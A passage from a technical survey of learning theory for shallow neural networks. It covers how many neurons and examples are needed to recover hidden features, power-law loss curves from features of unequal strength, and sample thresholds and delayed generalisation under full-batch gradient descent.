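| 1 | 100 | 100 | 461 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 670 | 461 |
| 3 | 1 million | 2,900 | 461 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 30,000 | 461 |

The theorem in *Learning sum of diverse features* requires √P/ε times as many neurons as for the correlation loss, where ε is the target error, so that every feature gets many neurons and the second layer can fit an unknown link function. Ren and colleagues summarise the requirement as P^(Ω(1/a_min)), which matches the case k = 4 with a strongest feature of order 1.

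The layer-wise result is more general in other ways. The student network can be built without knowing the link functions, the features need only be nearly perpendicular, and their number can grow almost as fast as √d. In a simulation with d = 64, 16 features and the link function h_3, the network had 8,192 ReLU neurons with random biases, or 512 per feature. After a million steps of online SGD, some neurons pointed almost exactly along single features, whereas none did in a network scaled to stay in the kernel regime.

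### Two ReLU neurons

All these results assume k > 2, which rules out ReLU. ReLU's degree-1 term leads to the unspecialised plateau, where all neurons share one direction before they separate. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, in which two ReLU neurons learn the sum of two other ReLU neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees to each other.

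They first prove that the correlation loss cannot separate the neurons. Among weight vectors of length 1, the loss is lowest when all of them point along the bisector, the line halfway between the two features. This holds for any number of student neurons, so extra neurons don't help. With more than two features, the loss is lowest when all the neurons point along the average of the features, if the angles between the features are all equal and at most 90 degrees.

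The squared loss has no such trap. If both weight vectors are non-zero, every point where its gradient is zero is either a perfect solution or a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow on the average loss reaches a perfect solution from almost every starting point, so one neuron per feature is enough in this case.

From a small initialisation, both neurons quickly turn towards the bisector and then grow until they reach a saddle. For perpendicular features, each neuron has length about 0.76 at the saddle, and the network leaves 13% of the target's mean square unexplained. The sum of the neurons is correct along the bisector, so only a change in their difference can reduce the error further. Small differences grow exponentially, and those in the plane of the two features grow twice as fast as those outside it, so the neurons tend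 to split towards the two features.

The input dimension affects only how long this takes. Each neuron's initial component along the splitting direction is about 1/√d of its length and grows exponentially, so the delay is proportional to log d. With independent Gaussian weights of fixed size per coordinate, the predicted delay is ½ log d, so going from d = 1,000 to d = 1,000,000 adds about 3.5 units of time. The proof of this rate requires an initialisation that shrinks as d grows and has suitable signs. Random weights have such signs with constant probability. In simulations, the time to leave the bisector grew roughly linearly with log d, while the time from there to the solution hardly changed.

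The favourable results for two neurons do not automatically extend to wider networks. Li and colleagues cite Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir, who found spurious local minima in wider ReLU networks. Gradient descent can get stuck in these minima even when the network has enough neurons to represent the target.

### Fitting data with about log n neurons

Fitting a training set can take far fewer neurons than recovering features. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study n training inputs that are all perpendicular to one another, which requires d ≥ n. The labels can be any non-zero numbers, without hidden features behind them. From a vanishingly small start, a ReLU network whose two layers start with weights of equal size fits all n labels with high probability once m exceeds about

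log n / log(4/3)

This recovers a 2025 result by Léo Dana and colleagues. A neuron can fit an example only if the example activates it at the start and its second-layer weight has the same sign as the label. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so all m neurons miss a given example with probability (3/4)^m. The expected number of missed examples, n(3/4)^m, falls below 1 at the width above. For n = 1,000, that width is about 24 neurons, and using 40 neurons reduces the expected number to 0.01.

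The logarithm arises as it does in the coupon collector's problem. The factor P is missing because each neuron here can fit about a quarter of all examples, whereas with an additive target each neuron recovers only one feature.

Town and colleagues also prove that the neurons become active one at a time. Each new one fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels have its sign, and then stops moving. The loss stays flat between these events. In a simulation with 6 neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times predicted by a short calculation from the starting weights.

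More neurons lead to a simpler solution, but only slowly. If the labels are bounded and of comparable size, a logarithmic number of neurons brings the sum of the squared weights within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Reaching the minimum requires one neuron that starts active on every example with a positive label and another that starts active on every example with a negative label, which realistically takes about 2^n neurons.

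### Predicting which neurons win

In the theorem of Ren and colleagues, the starting overlaps determine the winners, but nobody can calculate these overlaps in practice because the features are unknown. In *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, Pinson (2026) asked how much one can predict from the training data alone in two-layer ReLU networks for binary classification.

The question comes from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that would perform about as well if trained alone from the same starting weights. To find such subnetworks, researchers train the full network and remove the small weights. Pinson explains why some neurons grow large. Early in training, each neuron has a target direction, which is a weighted average of the examples that activate it. If δ is the angle between the neuron and this direction, the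 product of its incoming and outgoing weight lengths grows roughly as

exp(c t cos δ)

where t is time and c depends on the learning rate and the data. Suppose two neurons have the same target direction but cosines of 0.9 and 0.8. When ct reaches 50, the first has outgrown the second by a factor of about 150. The leading neurons then reduce the error, which slows the growth of all the others.

Pinson tested this on greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 neurons and 200 training images. With very small starting weights, a neuron's initial angle to its target direction largely predicted its final size. The angle after 500 steps, before the loss dropped, also predicted it well. Merging neurons that pointed in nearly the same direction reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With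 larger starting weights, the angles predicted final size less closely, and merging neurons changed the loss noticeably. Early angles still helped predict final size in that case, and also with 2,000 images.

Two effects limit such predictions. Groups of neurons with different target directions learn at different speeds, so a neuron that is still small may belong to a slower group. The target directions also move once the loss starts to fall, which can let a badly placed neuron catch up.

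A large neuron also may not be aligned with a hidden feature. The target directions come from a finite training set, so in high dimension they may largely reflect noise. For an additive target with k > 2, the gradient at a random start contains a clear signal about the features only with about d^k examples, so early angles would be of little use for predicting which neuron will find which feature.

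### Adding a neuron to a trained network

If a network has already learned P features and the target gains one more, a single new neuron can be enough to learn it. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a target that is the sum of P + 1 ReLU neurons with perpendicular unit weight vectors. The network starts with P neurons that exactly match the old features and one neuron with a very small weight vector in a random direction.

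When the second layer trains so much faster than the first that it always has the best weights for the current neurons, a neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to 1/|w|². The new neuron therefore turns while the old ones stay almost still. But the old neurons' second-layer weights change to compensate for the missing feature, then return to 1 as the new neuron finds it.

If d is at least of order P² and the number of examples at least of order d, the new neuron converges to the new feature with high probability. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on P, whereas learning all P + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of Pd examples. The search takes longer with more old features because the best second-layer weight for the new neuron is initially only about 1/P. The neuron therefore turns slowly for a time of order P before it converges exponentially.

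The condition on d comes from the starting direction. The loss has spurious minima, and to avoid them the new neuron must satisfy two conditions at the start:

- its component within the space of the old features is at most about 1/√P;
- its overlap with the new feature is not much below −1/P.

A random direction has a component of about √(P/d) in that space and an overlap of about d^(-1/2) with the new feature, which can be positive or negative. Both conditions therefore require d to be at least of order P². For 100 old features, this means a d of at least 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

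One experiment used 20 old features, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, with features that were random rather than exactly perpendicular. The fast second layer let the network learn the new feature with almost no damage to the old ones. Training both layers at the same rate also brought the training error close to zero, but it distorted the old features and gave a higher test error.

Boursier and Flammarion suggest that training several new neurons at once could relax the condition d ≥ P², since only one of them would have to start in a suitable direction. They saw similar behaviour in experiments with extra neurons but have no proof, because the new neurons would also interact with one another.

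## Features of unequal strength: recovery times and the shape of the loss curve

When a few features are equally strong, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly. When there are many features of widely different strengths, the network recovers them at different times. Each recovery is still abrupt, but together they can produce a smooth loss curve. If the strengths follow a power law, the loss also follows a power law over time.

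### From abrupt drops to a power law

Suppose that feature j has strength j^(-β) and that the network recovers each feature in a time inversely proportional to its strength, as it does when neurons start with equal overlaps. If the strongest feature takes one unit of time, feature j takes j^β. Perpendicular features contribute uncorrelated parts to the label, so recovering feature j reduces the loss by its squared strength, j^(-2β).

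By time t the network has recovered the first p = t^(1/β) features. The loss that remains is the sum of j^(-2β) over all j > p, which is close to the integral

p^(-(2β−1)) / (2β−1)

Substituting p = t^(1/β) gives

loss ≈ t^(-(2β−1)/β) / (2β−1)

The integral is finite only for β > 1/2. A network with m neurons can recover at most m separate features, so its loss levels off at about m^(-(2β−1)).

For β = 1 the strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t:

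| Time | Features recovered | Loss remaining | Next drop, as a share of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 1 | 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The early drops are visible, but the later ones are tiny even relative to the remaining loss, so on logarithmic axes the staircase soon looks like a straight line. The loss of a network with 100 neurons would follow this line until t = 100 and then stay at 0.6%.

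For β < 1/2, the many weak features account for most of the loss, so the result depends on their number P. If t_P is the time at which the network recovers the last one, the share of the loss remaining at an earlier time t is about

1 − (t/t_P)^((1−2β)/β)

At β = 1/4, for example, the network has recovered only one sixteenth of the features by time t_P/2, and three quarters of the loss remains. The loss curve steepens towards the end instead of flattening out like a power law.

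### Online SGD when k is above 2

Ren and colleagues proved this picture correct for additive targets with an even link function and k > 2. If the strengths are proportional to j^(-β) with β > 1/2, online SGD recovers feature j after about

j^β d^(k/2−1) / η

steps, up to logarithms. Between the first recoveries and the last, the loss is of order

m^(-(2β−1)) + (ηt / d^(k/2−1))^(-(2β−1)/β)

again up to logarithms and a small error that depends on the target accuracy. Here t counts steps. The factor d^(k/2−1) comes from the search phase and is the same for every feature. It therefore shifts the whole curve to later times, by a factor of 1,000 for k = 4 and d = 1,000, but leaves its slope unchanged.

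The order of recovery does not follow the strengths exactly, because the starting overlaps are random. For k = 4 and 1,000 neurons, the best squared overlap varies by about a quarter from feature to feature, while at β = 1 the tenth and eleventh strengths differ by only 10%. The network will often recover features this close in strength in reverse order. These swaps involve only features of similar strength, and the proof shows that they do not affect the exponent.

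A bigger complication is the learning rate. As in the recovery theorem, a constant η must shrink in proportion to the strength of the weakest feature that the network is meant to recover. At β = 1, a run tuned for 100 features needs a learning rate 100 times smaller than a run tuned for the strongest feature alone, so it also takes 100 times as long to find that strongest feature. Ren and colleagues therefore give a second law, in which η depends on the planned length of the run. The network then recovers the first p features from about p^(2β) d^(k−1) examples, times a power of P, and if it is wide enough the loss falls as

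n^(-(2β−1)/(2β))

When each run uses the best learning rate for its length, the exponent is half as large as it is within a single run at a constant rate. At β = 1, halving the loss takes four times as many examples with these tuned rates, but only twice as many steps within a single run. Wu warns in *Learning shallow neural networks in high dimensions* that the constant-rate exponent can mislead for this reason.

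Computing cost is roughly the number of neurons times the number of steps. At a constant learning rate, a fixed budget is best spent when the two terms of the loss are equal, which means t ~ m^β apart from the factors of d and η. The budget is then m^(1+β), and the loss falls as the budget to the power −(2β−1)/(1+β). The table gives the exponent b in each law of the form "loss ~ resource^(−b)":

| β | Steps, constant η | Examples, best η for each length | Neurons | Compute, constant η |
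|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |

Ren and colleagues used their simulation with 1,024 features to check the compute exponent for β = 0.8 and the link function h_4. The lowest loss at each compute budget fell slightly faster than the predicted power of −1/3, which they attribute to the finite number of features. They trained on the average loss, so this simulation does not test how sampling noise limits the learning rate.

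### Quadratic networks, where features do not decouple

For k > 2, a slightly larger overlap with one feature soon dominates the others, so each neuron can align with a single feature. For k = 2, feature j pulls a neuron with strength only a_j q_j, where a_j is the feature's strength and q_j is the neuron's overlap with it. All overlaps then grow exponentially, and in every neuron the overlap with the strongest feature grows fastest. Neurons learn weaker features only because the squared loss makes neurons repel each other, so the recovery of one feature depends on the recovery of the others.

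Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, solved this case for the target

y ∝ a_1((v_1·x)² − 1) + … + a_P((v_P·x)² − 1)

with a_j = j^(-β) and P growing more slowly than d. The student has m quadratic neurons and a factor 1/√m in front of its output. Rotating the neurons into one another leaves that output unchanged, so the overlap of a single neuron with a feature means little. Instead, the analysis follows the alignment g_j, the squared length of the projection of v_j onto the space that the neurons span. It is about m/d at a random start and 1 when the neurons capture the feature completely.

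The alignments are the diagonal entries of a P×P matrix G, whose other entries describe how the neurons mix the features. With A the diagonal matrix of strengths, and in suitable units of time, gradient flow on the average loss gives

dG/dt = AG + GA − 2GAG

This is a matrix Riccati equation, a differential equation with a quadratic term in the unknown matrix. If G is diagonal, it splits into P separate equations,

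dg_j/dt = 2a_j g_j (1 − g_j)

Each one describes S-shaped growth, in which g_j reaches one half after a time of log(d/m)/(2a_j).

A random starting matrix is not diagonal, so Ben Arous and colleagues place it between two diagonal ones, whose solutions they can write down. The equation preserves order, meaning that if one starting matrix exceeds another, in the sense that their difference has no negative eigenvalues, it does so at all later times, so the true solution stays between the other two. The starting size affects the recovery time only through a logarithm, so as d grows the two bounds give the same time for each feature. They need the bounds because G itself can behave irregularly. In an example with two features and two neurons, the alignment with the weaker feature did not rise steadily.

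In the original units, the network recovers feature j at time

√m · log(d/m) · √(a_1² + … + a_P²) · j^β

No power of d appears, since d^(k/2−1) is 1 for k = 2 and the search contributes only the logarithm. What happens next depends on whether β is above or below 1/2:

| | β > 1/2 | β < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | A fixed number | Proportional to P |
| Unit of time t | log d | P log d |
| Loss | t^(-(2β−1)/β) + m^(-(2β−1)) | Larger of 1 − C t^((1−2β)/β) and 1 − (m/P)^(1−2β) |
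| Learning rate as written | 1/d | 1/(d P^β) |
| Examples | d | d P^(1+β) |

The losses in the first column are correct up to constant factors, and those in the second hold until they reach zero. C is a constant, and the last two rows omit logarithms. When β is above 1/2, a few features carry most of the signal, so a small network does well. When β is below 1/2, more of the loss can remain. At β = 1/4, for example, 29% remains for a network with half as many neurons as features.

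The extra factor P^(-β) in the learning rate is the strength of the weakest feature, as in the case k > 2. When m is proportional to P, the converted value of η is 1/(d P^(β+1/2)) because of the 1/√m in front of the output. For β above 1/2, the theorem keeps the number of neurons fixed as d grows, so the strength of the weakest feature that the network can learn is constant and does not change the power of d. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that about dP examples are enough for β between 0 and 1/2, which would make their bound too large by a factor of P^β. At β = 0, where all features are equally strong, the bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

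For SGD, the proof uses an algorithm that makes the neurons' weight vectors perpendicular again after every step and afterwards fits their lengths on about m² fresh examples. The simulation used ordinary online SGD with d = 3,200, P = 2,400 features, β = 1 and batches of 3,200 examples. P was three quarters of d, which is outside the theorem's range, but the loss still followed a power law as compute increased. The power law therefore probably does not depend on the modified algorithm or on keeping P within that range.

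### The best achievable rates

Other algorithms might use the same examples better than online SGD. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit on how well any method can learn from a given number of examples. The targets are sums of a_j g_j(v_j·x) plus label noise, with strengths a_j proportional to j^(-β). "Hierarchical" refers only to this ranking by strength. The link functions g_j can differ, but each must be even and have a degree-2 Hermite term.

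A comparison of signal and noise gives the answer. A feature of strength a_j changes the average of y xxᵀ by about a_j along its own direction, while n examples leave noise of about √(d/n). The feature therefore becomes detectable at

n ~ d/a_j² = j^(2β) d

With n examples, about (n/d)^(1/(2β)) features are detectable. For β > 1/2, the undetected ones contribute an error of

(n/d)^(-(2β−1)/(2β))

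Each detected feature adds an estimation error of about d/n, and these errors add up to the same order. Once n exceeds P^(2β) d, all features are detectable and the error falls as Pd/n. For β < 1/2, the error hardly falls until n reaches about Pd. Defilippis and colleagues prove that these are the best possible rates for recovering the features, with errors weighted by squared strength. In the proof, d goes to infinity first, with P fixed, and then P becomes large.

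The exponent (2β−1)/(2β) also appears in Ren and colleagues' law when the learning rate is optimal for each run length. In their setting, online SGD is inefficient mainly in how it scales with dimension, since it needs d^(k−1) examples, compared with an optimum of d for targets with a degree-2 term.

A simple spectral method achieves the optimal rates. It computes the matrix

T(y_1) x_1x_1ᵀ + … + T(y_n) x_nx_nᵀ

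where T is a bounded, increasing function such as y/(1+|y|), which prevents a few large labels from dominating. Most eigenvalues of this matrix form a continuous band. Each detectable feature adds an eigenvalue outside the band, and the corresponding eigenvector overlaps with the feature. The gaps between eigenvalues show how many features to keep, so the method does not need to know β or the link functions. In a simulation with d = 2,000, P = 10 and β = 1, the slope of the error changed near n = 100d, as predicted.

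This method is related to early gradient descent. While the weights are small, each full-batch step multiplies every neuron's weight vector by the identity plus a small multiple of such a matrix, so repeated steps amplify the weights' components along the outlying eigenvectors. The squared loss would make T(y) the label itself, which is unbounded, so the theorem requires a modified loss. Defilippis and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network predicts at the optimal rate if its first-layer weights are random combinations of the recovered eigenvectors and ridge regression on separate data fits its second layer. This procedure replaces gradient training of the first layer.

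Link functions without a degree-2 term are harder to learn. For h_4, the feature appears at degree 2 only after the label is squared, which also squares the feature's strength. This raises the detection threshold for efficient iterative algorithms from j^(2β) d to j^(4β) d and halves the exponent of the error. At β = 1, the tenth feature needs about 10,000d examples instead of 100d. At d = 1,000, that is about 10 million examples, compared with about 100 billion for online SGD, leaving out constants and powers of P. With unlimited computing time, the original threshold probably still applies.

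In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) obtain the same exponents when P is proportional to d and the activation has no degree-2 term, as with tanh. Their derivation is heuristic, but it agrees with simulations. They also trained networks of different widths with Adam, a variant of SGD, on fixed datasets with d = 200 and 100 features. Test error was lowest when the number of neurons was close to the number of recoverable features, because wider networks used the surplus neurons to fit noise. The floor m^(-(2β−1)) does not account for this increase in error with extra width.

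The mechanism extends beyond two layers. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a target whose intermediate features are random polynomials of degree q in the input. A layer-by-layer spectral method recovers these features in order of strength. The thresholds have d^q in place of d, and the exponent is the same for β > 1/2. The method is given the layered structure in advance, and the proof for this range of β covers only a linear output function.

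### Scaling laws measured in large models

The loss of large language models also falls roughly as a power law in training data, model size and compute. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that these smooth curves arise from many discrete skills, called quanta. The theorems on two-layer networks prove that gradient descent can produce a power law in this way, but they assume that the feature strengths themselves follow a power law.

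In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar sum of abrupt transitions for many architectures with small initial weights, but they call the power-law strengths "an assumption, not a prediction". In their experiment, a network with Fourier features, built to have such strengths, followed the predicted power law, while a standard network trained on the raw input did not.

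Power laws are common in data, including word frequencies and the power spectrum of natural images, but Nguyen and Barbier note that these quantities do not directly measure how important a feature is. The exponent of a measured loss curve cannot confirm that feature strengths follow a power law either, because the formula (2β−1)/(2β) can produce any value between 0 and 1. A data exponent of 0.1 would imply β = 0.56, and one of 0.3 would imply β = 0.71. Testing the explanation would require measuring the strengths independently of the loss.

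There is more direct evidence for abrupt learning under a smooth average. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks that occurred with different frequencies. Each task's loss collapsed suddenly, more frequent tasks usually first, while the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical single drop. Here the frequencies were again chosen by the experimenters. When some tasks built on others, the order also depended on which parts the network had already learned, which a sum of independent features leaves out. In language models, the quanta that researchers extract often do not correspond to interpretable skills, according to *What do Language Models Learn and When?*

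A different theory, from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), already predicts measured exponents. Correlations between tokens (words or parts of words) weaken with distance, and a model can use them only where they exceed the sampling noise, so more data lets it use longer contexts. The theory combines two exponents, one for how fast these correlations weaken with distance and one for how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Without any fitted parameters, its predictions closely matched the data-scaling exponents of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text collections.

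This theory has the same structure as the detection argument for features, with distances in the text replacing features ranked by strength. Its exponents, however, come from measurements on text. A power-law loss can also arise without power-law feature strengths. Barkeshli and colleagues, whom Cagnetta and colleagues cite, found power-law scaling on synthetic data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs.

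## Training on a fixed dataset: how many samples per input dimension

Scaling laws give the number of examples only up to a constant factor, but that factor can determine whether a network trained repeatedly on a single dataset learns anything. Montanari and Wang study full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all n examples, and let n and the input dimension d grow with n/d fixed. They also fix the numbers of neurons and features, and train only the first layer. In phase retrieval, for example, a single neuron finds the feature if n/d is above about 6 and fails below that, although other efficient methods succeed at any ratio above 1/2.

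### Easy and hard directions

Reusing training examples complicates the theory. With fresh examples, a closed set of differential equations for the overlaps describes training, but Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, point to significant differences when examples are reused. A reused example has already changed the weights, so the network responds to it differently than to a new one. Montanari and Wang account for this with dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that follows a typical example and a typical weight coordinate through all earlier steps. The equations get longer with every step, but they depend on the number of samples n and the input dimension d only through their ratio.

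Montanari and Wang split the space of the features into an easy and a hard part. A direction is hard if the average of x's coordinate along it is zero, even among inputs with the same label and the same coordinates along the easy directions. For a single feature, this means that the generative exponent is at least 2. Four of the targets from earlier sections split as follows:

| Target | Easy directions | Hard directions |
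|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | v | None |
| z² | None | v |
| z_1 + z_2 + z_1² − z_2² | v_1 + v_2 and v_1 − v_2 | None |
| z_1 + z_2 + z_1² + z_2² | v_1 + v_2 | v_1 − v_2 |

In the last row, swapping z_1 and z_2 leaves the label unchanged, so nothing in the data favours v_1 − v_2 over its negative.

Dandi and colleagues showed that, under some conditions on the network, gradient descent learns the easy directions in a fixed number of steps at any positive ratio n/d. Along a hard direction, a step can only amplify a neuron's existing overlap. This overlap starts at about d^(-1/2), so it is still of that order after any fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang prove that the weights stay uncorrelated with the hard directions during these steps. Combining the weights from several steps doesn't help either.

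The neurons nevertheless keep changing. If all directions are hard, these changes only fit chance patterns in the training set, which lowers the training error but not the test error.

### How the Hessian points to a hard direction

Once the network has learned the easy directions, the gradient becomes small and the weights are close to a saddle of the training loss. The next stage depends on the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, so small displacements in that direction grow.

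For a single neuron that computes σ(w·x), the Hessian is the average of g_i x_i x_iᵀ over the training examples, with

g_i = ℓ″ σ′(w·x_i)² + ℓ′ σ″(w·x_i)

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output. For the squared loss, ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is f(x_i) − y_i. The second term is then negative if the output is too low and the activation curves upwards.

In phase retrieval, the examples whose outputs are much too low mostly have large labels. A label of 9 means that v·x is 3 or −3, so the example contributes 9g_i to the curvature along v, compared with g_i on average along an unrelated direction. Because g_i tends to be negative for such examples, the loss curves downwards more strongly along v than elsewhere. This contribution doesn't depend on the sign of v·x, so the Hessian can reveal a hard direction that the average gradient cannot.

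As in the spectral method of Defilippis and colleagues, most eigenvalues form a continuous band, and the feature shows up only if an eigenvalue separates from the band and its eigenvector overlaps with v. The band narrows as n/d increases, so this happens only when n/d is above a threshold. For gradient descent, the separated eigenvalue must also be negative and lie below the band.

In a wide network with m neurons, the Hessian has m² blocks, one for each pair of neurons. If the loss is convex in the output, the m diagonal blocks determine the lowest eigenvalue up to an error of order 1/m. Each neuron then has its own threshold, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these.

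This is hard to prove because g_i depends on the weights, which depend on the same examples. Montanari and Wang show that this dependence changes the Hessian only by a low-rank matrix. Its rank depends on the numbers of steps, neurons and features, but not on d. The band therefore stays the same, and only isolated eigenvalues need separate treatment.

In the final stage, the weights move along the separated eigenvector. The overlap grows exponentially from about d^(-1/2), so it becomes substantial after a number of steps proportional to log d.

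### Phase retrieval with one neuron

Montanari and Wang tested their prediction on noiseless phase retrieval, y = (v·x)², with one neuron and a GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. They used the Huber loss, which keeps the weights g_i bounded because it is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. Under the squared loss, very large labels could extend the band of eigenvalues downwards without limit, so that no eigenvalue could separate from it.

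The neuron started in a random direction and took at most 1,000 steps with learning rate η = 1.5. This rate can be thousands of times the online SGD limit of about 1/d because each step averages over more than d examples. A run counted as successful if the final overlap was at least 0.5. With 60 runs at each ratio n/d, for d from 1,000 to 4,000, the success rate rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around n/d = 6, consistent with the predicted threshold of 6.0.

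| Method | Approximate n/d needed | Examples at d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best known efficient method | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| GeLU neuron, spectral start | 1.2 | 4,800 |
| 5 GeLU neurons, random start | 3.5 | 14,000 |
| Bounded quadratic neuron, random start | 3.6 | 14,400 |
| GeLU neuron, random start | 6.0 | 24,000 |

Even unlimited computing time would not lower the value of 0.5. The spectral start points the neuron along the leading eigenvector of a matrix that resembles the Hessian but weights the examples optimally. It reduces the data requirement by a factor of about 5, so a run from a random start uses most of its data to find a first rough direction.

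Gradient descent needs 12 times the optimal ratio of samples to input dimension because it is in effect a spectral method with poorly chosen weights g_i, which the loss and the activation fix. The ratio stays above the optimum even when the activation resembles the target. The bounded quadratic neuron, 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), is close to z² for small z but still needs about 7 times the optimal ratio.

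The first steps of training make the weighting worse. At the random starting point, the Hessian of the GeLU neuron points towards v if n/d is above 4.35. After 10 steps the threshold is 5.85, and extrapolation to long times gives 6.05. For the bounded quadratic neuron, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.2 and then to 3.6. Presumably, overfitting shrinks the errors that carry the information about v. In moderate dimensions, log d is small, so the neuron may find v before this process is complete, at a somewhat lower n/d than predicted.

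The figure for 5 neurons is based on the best neuron in each run. It suggests that adding neurons lowers the threshold, but experiments on wider networks take too much compute to show how far it can fall. When the neuron count grew in proportion to the dimension, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200, the threshold rose slightly. The theory covers one neuron or a large number, but nothing in between.

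### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is a delayed form of generalisation. The network first fits its training data without doing better on new data, and much later, often abruptly, the gap between training and test error closes. The two stages of gradient descent can produce this delay because overfitting starts immediately, while a hard feature takes about log d steps to emerge.

In a run by Montanari and Wang with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss of a GeLU neuron fell at first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. After about 80 steps, the neuron turned towards v, its overlap rose to almost 1, and the gap between the losses closed. Both losses then levelled off at about 0.6, because a GeLU neuron outputs almost zero for very negative inputs and so cannot represent z². The neuron therefore generalised in this experiment only in the sense that its training and test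 errors were equal, and its predictions remained inaccurate.

The delay depends on the ratio:

| n/d | Steps until the neuron finds the feature |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never during the run |
| 10 | About 300 |
| 15 | About 100 |
| 17.5 | About 80 |
| 50 | Few, with almost no gap between the errors |

Near the threshold, the separated eigenvalue lies only just below the band, so the component along v grows hardly faster than the noise. If Δ is the distance between the eigenvalue and the band, the overlap needs roughly

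(log d) / (2ηΔ)

steps to grow from d^(-1/2) to a substantial size. The runs at ratios of 10 and 15 used η = 0.5, so by this estimate their delays correspond to a Δ of about 0.03 and 0.09. Far above the threshold, Δ is larger, and there is also less overfitting to undo.

The delay depends much less on the dimension. Raising d from 5,000 to 5,000,000 at the same ratio would less than double it. ReLU and the bounded quadratic activation produced the same two stages, although the theorems require a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

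### What is proved, and how the threshold compares

Montanari and Wang prove that the Hessian has a sharp threshold after any fixed number of steps, as n and d go to infinity. They also prove a version for long training, where the number of steps goes to infinity only after n and d, assuming that the mean-field equations converge.

The argument from the Hessian to learning is heuristic. Finding a hard feature takes about log d steps, and no theorem covers that many steps of gradient descent in this setting. The argument relies on the weights staying near the same saddle, with nearly the same Hessian, until the overlap has grown. The simulations support this, but (log d)/2 is only about 4 at these dimensions, so they can't separate the two stages cleanly.

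Physicists had already described the same mechanism for phase retrieval. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) studies it by counting the minima of the training loss and checking their stability. Below a threshold on n/d, the typical minima are stable and trap gradient descent from a random start. Above it, they have a direction of descent towards the feature. The predicted threshold agrees well with experiments and with an earlier estimate of about 4.0 by Tony Bonnaire, Giulio Biroli and Chiara Cammarota. A neuron that starts with a substantial overlap has a different threshold, below which it gets stuck at a minimum with a somewhat larger overlap than it started with. Montanari and Wang consider the statistical-physics picture of the earlier work correct, but note that its calculations are in general not exact even for large d.

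For targets with several features, the best threshold for efficient algorithms was less certain. Researchers had calculated it from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm, but the calculation assumed a little initial information about the features. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) proved that a spectral method reaches the same threshold without this information. Their method weights each example by a small matrix instead of a single number, so it can search for several directions jointly. The large matrix built from these weighted examples is also the Hessian of a simple quadratic loss. The threshold is optimal among spectral methods of this form, but it is still a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do better.

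Gradient descent falls short of the best methods in more than the amount of data it needs. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study how low a training error efficient algorithms can reach at a fixed n/d, and the test error that comes with it. Above a certain ratio, the training loss has a single best solution, which overlaps with the feature, and suitable algorithms can find it. Below that ratio, there may be many separate solutions of nearly equal quality. Montanari and Zhou construct an algorithm for this harder range, which they expect but do not prove is the best possible.

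In the simulation, the target was a ReLU function and the learner used the mismatched activation z + √2(z² − 1). Gradient descent on the unit sphere closely matched the predicted training and test errors of the new algorithm, but a version of approximate message passing that used the true link function had a much lower test error. Gradient descent therefore minimised the training loss well, and the remaining error came from minimising the wrong loss.

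### Every feature from nearly d examples

Having enough samples to learn the first hard direction doesn't guarantee that the network learns the whole target. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does learn the whole target for polynomials of several features, but their theorem gives a less precise sample size and assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other.

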